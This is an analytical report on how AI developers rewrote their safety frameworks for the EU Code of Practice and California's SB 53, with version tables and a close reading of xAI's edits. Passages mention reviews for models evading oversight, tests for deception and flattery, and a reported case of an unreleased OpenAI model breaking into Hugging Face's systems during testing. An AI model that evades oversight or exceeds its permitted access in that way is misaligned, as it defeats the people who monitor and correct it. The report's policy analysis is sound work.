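# How AI developers revised their safety frameworks for the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

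## Safety frameworks, the EU Code and SB 53

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of large AI models sets out how it will test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and how it will respond to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies wrote these documents voluntarily for about two years before two sets of rules gave them legal weight. These are the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which dates from July 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Between August 2025 and mid-2026, most of the leading developers rewrote their frameworks or added new ones. Whether the new texts bind developers more tightly depends largely on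 their wording, and sometimes on a single verb.

### How a safety framework works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to having safeguards in place. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI classes the ability to help someone with only basic scientific training make a known biological weapon as a "High" capability. It undertakes not to release a model with this ability until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and finds thresholds of this kind in nine. METR is a research organisation that put forward the idea of such policies in 2023, so it is not a detached observer, but its comparison quotes the companies' own texts at length.

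To keep the promise, the developer first has to test the model in a way that brings out its full abilities, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. It then has to judge whether the results show that the model has crossed the threshold. For biology, OpenAI asks whether the model gives novices "meaningful" help beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them, which leaves room for disagreement. Next, the developer has to apply safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Others, such as filters and monitoring, limit what ordinary users can get from the model.

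The developer also needs to decide what it will do if the safeguards are not ready. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models in that case. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

The first company to try a safety framework did so in September 2023, before any government had asked for one. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, first published on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government, companies that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, in France. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to name the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and not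 to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The commitments had thus made a practice of a few firms into something like an industry norm, though at least eight of the twenty signatories had no framework on METR's list. The commitments were voluntary, and no regulator could fine a company for breaking them.

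### The EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on every provider (in practice, developer) of a general-purpose AI model. It places further duties on the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI among its examples.

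The Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that independent experts drafted the Code and that it was published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter, which calls for a safety framework, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. In that chapter's first commitment, signatories agree to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from their models acceptable.

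Signing the Code is optional, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the duties under the Act apply either way. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code to identify gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. It also said that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

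The Commission asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that it would know who meant to follow the Code when the duties began on 2 August. On 1 August it confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool and named the first signatories (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Euronews put the first group at 26 (*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). The list has since changed, and the Commission's page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

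Meta declined to sign the Code and was still outside it at the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The European Commission confirms that xAI signed only that chapter and must meet its transparency and copyright duties some other way. Of the twelve companies on METR's list with a published framework, seven have accepted the Safety and Security chapter. The other five are Meta, Magic, Naver, G42 and NVIDIA.

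Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU later amended the AI Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the Commission explained when enforcement began. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

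For the first year, a developer could rewrite its framework for the Code without risking a fine from the Commission. The AI Office spent that year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* nonetheless describes dialogue as the "first tool of choice", with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue fails. Staffing may also encourage dialogue, as a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 34 people on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

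### SB 53

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 took up the group's recommendations, but legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

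The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a safety framework only from "large frontier developers", which it defines by training compute and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as a basic transparency report with each new model. The statute names no companies, and the thresholds may change, since from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether the definitions need updating.

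Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, follow and prominently publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Signatories of the EU Code send their frameworks to the AI Office through a confidential platform, whereas the public can read the frameworks required by SB 53 on the companies' websites, except for passages redacted to protect trade secrets or security.

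Most importantly, SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. A company faces a civil penalty if it fails to do so, fails to publish a compliant framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a serious incident. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Other laws may also apply to the same documents. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, points to California's False Advertising Law.

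A million-dollar penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, while the EU's ceiling is 3%. Penalties for multiple violations could add up, but it is uncertain how violations would be counted. If a developer skips a test it had promised for five models, that might be one violation or five. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework.

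### What the rules leave to the developer

Developers write their own frameworks under both regimes. SB 53 lists ten subjects, and the developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The Assembly committee said that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". On a plain reading, a company that described a weak approach to testing and then followed it would have met the duty.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, explains that SB 53 deliberately lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold much of the expertise. In return, the companies disclose their evidence, and the state can check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of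 California, 2026) outlined proposals, not yet adopted, for the state to set baseline safety standards instead of companies.

The Code is more demanding about form. Signatories must sort each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, but they define the tiers themselves. The Code's Measure 1.1, quoted in METR (2025), calls for "a high-level description" of the company's processes and measures.

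Regulators therefore largely enforce text that the company wrote. In California, the Attorney General could sue over any firm commitment in a framework but mostly not over vague ones, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to write "may". Companies also have some reason to be specific, because an empty document might not count as compliant, and in Europe the AI Office can keep asking questions until it gets details.

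Vague wording is common in these documents. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision. They also scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in so young a field, but the field's youth explains the vague wording less well. They calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion, which suggests that much of the vagueness is a choice.

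### Judging a change

In a hypothetical example, an old framework reads "Before each release, we will test the model for the ability to help make biological weapons," and the new version changes "will" to "may." A company that skips the test would violate the old version but not the new one, so the edit weakens the commitment. Changing "may" to "will" would strengthen it.

A commitment is removed if the sentence disappears and nothing replaces it anywhere. It is relocated if it remains only in another document, or only as a recommendation that the company does not bind itself to follow. Relocation needs its own category because a developer may now keep both a voluntary safety policy, such as Anthropic's RSP, and a compliance framework written to meet its legal duties. Moving a promise out of the compliance framework probably puts it beyond the reach of SB 53's penalty for breaking one's own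 framework. This is uncertain because the statute defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy arguably fits that definition too. The ban on materially false statements applies in either case.

Few real edits are as simple as replacing "will" with "may". A company can extend a test to more models and weaken the verb in the same sentence, and the two changes should then be judged separately. A framework can also double in length without adding any obligations, so length is a poor measure of how much it requires. All four terms describe a framework's text, not the developer's conduct. A developer that now writes "may test" might still run every test it ran before, but it would not be breaking a commitment if it stopped.

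## Which documents each company issued, and when

Between February 2025 and July 2026, eleven developers issued thirty versions of their safety frameworks. Most of the dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version from the twelve developers on METR's list. In the last column, an edit revises the existing document, a replacement substitutes a substantially new one, and a compliance framework is a separate document alongside a voluntary policy that the company keeps.

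| Date | Developer | Document | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Feb 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | First framework |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Edit |
| 6 Feb 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | First framework |
| 8 Feb 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First framework |
| 9 Feb 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First framework |
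| 10 Feb 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, draft | First framework |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | First framework |
| 17 Feb 2025 | NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | First framework |
| 20 Feb 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework, second draft | Edit |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | Edit |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Edit |
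| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | Edit |
| 20 Aug 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework | Edit |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Edit |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) 1 | Compliance framework |
| 30 Dec 2025 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Edit under a new title |
| Feb 2026 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Edit |
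| 24 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Replacement |
| 2 Mar 2026 | Anthropic | FCF 1.1 | Edit |
| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 | Edit |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Replacement |
| 17 Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Edit |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.2 | Edit |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.3 | Edit |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) | Compliance framework |
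| 8 Jun 2026 | Anthropic | FCF 1.2 | Edit |
| 30 Jun 2026 | xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Edit |
| 7 Jul 2026 | Naver | AI Safety Framework 2.0 | Replacement |
| 8 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | Edit |
| 24 Jul 2026 | Anthropic | FCF 2 | Edit |

Eight companies published safety frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025, before either the EU Code of Practice or SB 53. The Seoul signatories had agreed to have a framework by the summit in France, which was held around the same time. Seven of the eight companies were publishing a framework for the first time.

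A second cluster of documents begins in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. But when SB 53 took effect, only Anthropic and xAI had issued anything new in the preceding weeks. Google DeepMind's latest version dated from a week before Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI's from April 2025, and Meta's and Microsoft's from February 2025. To the extent that SB 53 covered these four companies, policies they had written before the law existed had to serve as their legal frameworks, for about a month at Microsoft and almost five months at OpenAI.

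### Edits and replacements

Google DeepMind and Microsoft each edited their existing document. Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 in a post titled *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, saying it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. For version 3.1, it listed six changes in the document itself. Zhu found no separate compliance framework published by either company, so each edited document presumably also has to meet any legal duty.

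Microsoft also listed six changes, in a change log of under 300 words, and cited regulation as the reason for one of them: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, but the new text has it do so at least every twelve. Twelve months is also the longest interval that the Code allows a signatory between assessments of its framework.

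Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 and gave the new one a different name. By Zhu's count, Meta left about half of the old document's 49 commitments intact and added 57 new ones. An entry in the change log, an appendix on page 44, records that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta gave no reason in that entry.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, issued its second framework in July 2026. It had previously aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In a press release, Naver said it was replacing this single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. The revision has no obvious link to the EU or California. Naver has not signed the Code, and the press release passage that Zhu quotes is about how to assess a system and doesn't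 mention either law.

xAI has revised its framework four times and explained none of the revisions. Zhu looked for a changelog, a version history, a post or a statement, and found nothing. The title and date of the December 2025 version do suggest a purpose. "Frontier AI framework" is SB 53's own name for the document it requires, and xAI adopted that name two days before the law took effect. The next revision came on 30 June 2026, about a month before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers.

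xAI may have violated SB 53 by not explaining its June revision. The law requires a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new text with a justification within thirty days. If the law covers xAI and the June changes were material, xAI had to publish a justification by the end of July. But SB 53 doesn't define "material modification," so xAI could argue that it didn't have to give one. The December revision came too early for the requirement to apply.

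A new title is a poor guide to how much a company changed its framework. When xAI renamed its framework, it altered only 4 of the 43 commitments that Zhu traced and added 5. Six months later it altered 34 of 48 but kept the title. Anthropic kept the name of the RSP for version 3.0 but altered or dropped 60 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2, so the table lists it as a replacement. These counts depend on judgement about which changes are material. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no second person coded the texts independently. The gap between 4 changes and 34 is too wide for this to matter much, but small differences between companies may not be meaningful.

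Version numbers can also mislead. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file at the same address or under the same label without announcing a new version. Most of the replacements fixed typography, links or a misspelt name. But on 28 March 2025 Meta posted a new file, still labelled version 1.1, that narrowed the framework's scope to exclude models that merely match the most advanced ones. xAI replaced its August 2025 framework after two days, deleting "AISI" from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological-weapons filter. Anyone who quotes "version 1.1" or "the August version" therefore needs to know what day the file was downloaded.

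### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first to set a compliance framework beside a voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it announced the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it described as "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic considers best practice, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. Because the FCF now covers the legal minimum, an RSP that differs from the law could be stricter on some points and laxer on others.

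Anthropic released RSP 3.0 about two months later but did not present it as a response to SB 53 or the Code. In the announcement, which Zhu quotes, Anthropic said it was aiming for "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". It published a Frontier Safety Roadmap on the same day and has issued two versions of a policy on reporting breaches of the RSP. Four smaller revisions of the RSP followed between April and July 2026, and METR lists version 3.4 as current.

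The FCF has gone through four versions. Anthropic's own changelog, which Zhu reproduces from the July 2026 document, gives this history:

| Version | Date | Anthropic's account, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 Dec 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 Mar 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four systemic risk categories; introduced early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 Jun 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons; aligned terms with RSP 3.1 and 3.2 |
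| 2 | 24 Jul 2026 | Revised the automated-research threshold again to match RSP 3.4; corrected terms |

Version 1.1 seems to have been the most extensive revision, as it touched every risk category. Anthropic said it made those changes to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Judging by Anthropic's description, version 2 was one of the smaller revisions, despite the jump in number from 1.2. None of the reasons in the changelog refers to a regulator or a change in the law.

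The dates suggest that Anthropic revises its voluntary safety policy (the RSP) first, at least on thresholds. It then updates its compliance framework (the FCF), which California can enforce, within days or weeks. FCF 1.1 came six days after RSP 3.0, FCF 1.2 came forty days after RSP 3.2, and FCF 2 came sixteen days after RSP 3.4, whose new threshold it adopted.

Anthropic has withdrawn versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 of the FCF from the portal where it hosts the document, leaving only the July 2026 text, so readers cannot check the changelog against the earlier versions. At least one of those versions was public in spring 2026. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, an aggregator's page, has a copy of METR's 20 March 2026 list, which links to an FCF dated that month.

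The withdrawal matters because SB 53 holds a company to its own framework. If California's Attorney General investigated Anthropic's conduct in January 2026, the relevant promises would be in version 1, which the public can no longer read on the portal. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the text from Anthropic, but a journalist or researcher would have to find someone who had saved a copy. The voluntary policy, the RSP, is much easier to trace because all nine versions remain available. Anthropic also published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every changed word, for five of the revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

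When Anthropic announced the FCF, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not abandon their transparency commitments "quietly later". In the FCF, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, which goes further than the justification the statute requires. However, readers can't check the changelog themselves and have to take Anthropic's word for it.

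### OpenAI before and after May 2026

OpenAI last revised its voluntary policy in April 2025, before either the Code or SB 53 was final. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the revision to the growing abilities of OpenAI's models, which made real-world safeguards more important. OpenAI promised a sharper focus on particular risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance for its staff.

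This was still the only safety framework OpenAI had published when SB 53 took effect. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly named it as its SB 53 framework, but a dispute in February 2026 is good evidence that it served that purpose.

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework in biology but not in AI self-improvement. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), the group argued that the framework required special safeguards for such a model against risks such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI had released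 it without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. A spokesperson expressed confidence that OpenAI had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

The Preparedness Framework very probably served as OpenAI's SB 53 framework by default, though this is an inference. In the defence that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the framework's wording and did not argue that the Midas Project had picked the wrong document. That would have been a strange choice if the framework had no standing under SB 53. The alternative is also worse for OpenAI, because if the law covered the company and this was not its SB 53 framework, it had failed to publish one for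 almost five months. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

The same dispute shows that a company can change how it reads a framework without issuing a new version. OpenAI conceded that the wording of one of the framework's more important conditions was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it left the framework unchanged. Anyone who read only the framework in February would have missed OpenAI's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

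OpenAI published its compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), on 28 May 2026. Microsoft's framework has the same name. The FGF's stated purpose is to explain how OpenAI's practices align with "emerging legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the company's Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and applies the relevant parts of that framework to particular legal duties.

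OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) has a different status in each jurisdiction. For the period after 28 May, it is the company's framework for California, as it states: "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework". For Europe, it is only a public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which outsiders cannot read in full. OpenAI also has a Preparedness Framework, so it has at least three documents on the same risks. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the FGF, and it applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model.

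OpenAI's FGF and Preparedness Framework are not fully separate. OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices, and the FGF refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. A lawyer could use that reference to argue that at least the appendix belongs to the SB 53 framework. That would be harder to argue for the rest of the Preparedness Framework, including the cybersecurity condition at issue in February. If the Midas Project brought the same complaint about a model released in June, OpenAI could reply, as it did not in February, that the promise is in a voluntary policy.

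The rules for updating the FGF also reflect its legal purpose. Safety staff and executives may propose changes, but OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the Code. OpenAI promises to review the FGF at least every twelve months and to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update.

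OpenAI has continued to use its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for its most pressing decisions. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems that OpenAI is building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The reasons Constantin reports concern what the models could do and do not include SB 53 or the Code. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the Critical threshold, a judgement the company still made using the Preparedness Framework.

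### Developers that changed little or nothing

Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA have each published one version of their framework, all in February 2025. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024 and updated some baseline scores in it later that month. Zhu found no later version from any of the five, so their public commitments predate both the Code and SB 53.

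Some of these companies may have written new documents that are not public. As signatories of the Code, Amazon and Cohere would have to send the AI Office each update to a framework for models with systemic risk within five business days. Amazon could therefore have sent the office an update without changing the page on its website.

California differs because SB 53 requires publication. Zhu's collection includes nine documents published alongside companies' main frameworks, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. However, Zhu gathered these to find out where missing commitments had gone, not to find SB 53 documents, so Amazon, Microsoft or NVIDIA could have published a separate SB 53 document that the collection lacks. All three easily exceed the law's revenue threshold, so whether each needs one depends on whether it has trained a model above the computing threshold. Smaller firms such as Magic may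 not exceed the revenue threshold.

The French developer Mistral has never published a safety framework, although it signed the Seoul commitments. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed it among six signatories that had not published one, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework, and gave it an F in that category. Mistral has signed the Code, so it may have a framework that only regulators have read.

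## How xAI turned legal text into framework text

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is a useful worked example because it redrafted its framework once for California and then, it seems, again for Europe. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) dates from 20 August, almost six weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, is nearly the same document with new sentences inserted. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, follows the structure of the EU Code.

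The December text closely follows the August one. In August, a sentence about a biology test ran from one page to the next, with a footnote and a page number between its halves. In December, the footnote's text and the number 4 appear in the middle of that sentence, so someone at xAI presumably pasted the passage from the August file. xAI changed so little that a reader can match almost every new sentence to a clause of the statute.

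### The ten subjects in SB 53

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 added to California law, lists the ten subjects a framework must cover. The table shortens the statute's wording and puts xAI's December text beside it.

| Subject in SB 53 | xAI's text in December 2025 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and best practices agreed across the industry | Names two standards and an industry body; "We evaluate these during annual reviews" | Two sentences |
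| 2. Thresholds for recognising abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Numerical limits on two tests | Nothing |
| 3. Mitigations that respond to the results | Safety training, instructions to the model, filters | Nothing |
| 4. Review of results and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Reviews that include "assessing benchmark results" and "mitigation effectiveness" | One sentence |
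| 5. Third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Work with government bodies, testing firms and academics | Nothing |
| 6. Updates to the framework, their triggers, and how the developer decides that a modified model needs a new public report | Updates "before major new capabilities are launched, and in response to incidents" | Part of a sentence |
| 7. Cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | "encryption of model weights, role-based access controls, and real-time monitoring" | One sentence |
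| 8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them | Three ways of spotting incidents, then a list of possible responses | One sentence and the three ways |
| 9. Internal governance that makes sure all this happens | "Risk owners are also responsible for periodic audits to enforce framework implementation" | One sentence |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight | "we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout" | One sentence |

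xAI wrote something new on seven of the ten subjects. For thresholds, mitigations and third parties, it relied on what it had already published in August.

xAI also added the claim, near the top, that its framework "complies with" SB 53. This is the best public sign that xAI considers itself covered by the law. xAI copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote, replacing its own higher threshold of more than a hundred deaths.

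In August, xAI wrote that it "will allow" employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously. In December it changed this to "we allow", presenting the plan as existing practice. The change may reflect a duty under SB 53 that began two days later. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law requires large developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

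### Procedures and single sentences

Much of the wording xAI added is lightly rephrased from the statute. The statute's reference to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" became "oversight evasion" in xAI's framework. The statute has developers review a model before they "use it extensively internally", and xAI reviews it before "extensive rollout". xAI also renamed its "Responsibility for Risks" section "Governance Approach", which is close to the statute's "internal governance practices".

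The December edits produced something like a procedure only for incidents. xAI assigns its "risk owners", the staff responsible for particular risks, to watch for incidents. They may learn of one through testing, automated alerts, or public comments on X, the social network where Grok answers users. The edits improved detection, but the four responses the framework lists had already been published in August, and all remain optional: xAI may contact law enforcement, cut off user accounts, shut a system down temporarily, or review the event afterwards.

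xAI's sentence on model weights is short but concrete enough that an investigator could check whether the company encrypts its weights and restricts access by role. It omits unauthorised changes to the weights, which SB 53 also covers, although the same access controls would presumably help prevent them.

The sentence on oversight evasion would be much harder to check. xAI doesn't define an "extensive" rollout, say who carries out the review, or describe a result that would delay the rollout. Elsewhere, xAI names two tests relevant to loss of control. One compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and the other measures flattery. Neither directly measures whether a model can evade the people and software monitoring it. xAI also says it may publish the share of its code that its own models write. That share would be a natural measure of internal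 use, but xAI doesn't connect it to the review.

The sentence on release reviews is slightly more informative because it gives an example of what reviewers look at, namely scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. xAI does not explain how reviewers judge whether a mitigation is effective. It had already named several tests for biology and cybersecurity in August, so the new sentence mostly links existing tests to the decision to release a model.

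xAI cites the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ISO/IEC 42001, which is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. xAI says it integrates these into its tests and safeguards, and gives "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus" as an example. WMDP is a public set of questions, so it is hard to tell what aligning it would involve. xAI doesn't identify any practice in this passage that it adopted because one of the standards recommended it.

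The same passage contains xAI's only reference to annual reviews. SB 53 separately requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. xAI says it looks at outside standards during these reviews, but it never promises to hold the reviews or describes what else they cover. A sympathetic reader would take the promise as implied.

The new sentence on governance makes risk owners responsible for auditing whether the company follows its framework. Risk owners also have to reduce the risks, so xAI could be asking them to audit their own work. The EU Code, by contrast, presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, a senior executive who monitors risk management does not also run the research or product work that creates the risk. xAI could have separate auditors in practice, but its December text doesn't require them.

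xAI left out half of the sixth subject. A developer has to describe both what prompts it to update its framework and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. xAI covered the updates but wrote nothing on modified models.

xAI's December document ends with a disclosure about training data under AB 2013, another California law. The disclosure gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, which suggests that some of these models are variants of one another. If xAI releases another variant, an outsider can't tell from the framework whether xAI will treat it as substantially modified and report on it.

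Overall, the December insertions strengthened the framework, because each new sentence describes something xAI could fail to do. If xAI deployed a model throughout the company without any review, it would violate its own framework and, if the law applies, SB 53. But a cursory review would probably comply.

### The Code's assessment sequence

SB 53 lists subjects, whereas the EU Code sets out a process. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer first lists the risks that could arise from the model, drawing on research, past incidents and information from the AI Office. It then studies their characteristics and identifies the systemic ones, which always include the four risks the Code specifies. The developer writes scenarios for each systemic risk.

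Next, the developer analyses each risk. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents and forecasts of technical progress. It tests the model and uses the results and the scenarios to work out how harm could arise. It then estimates the probability and severity of that harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number, a range or a label such as "moderate", so developers don't have to give a precise figure that the evidence may not support.

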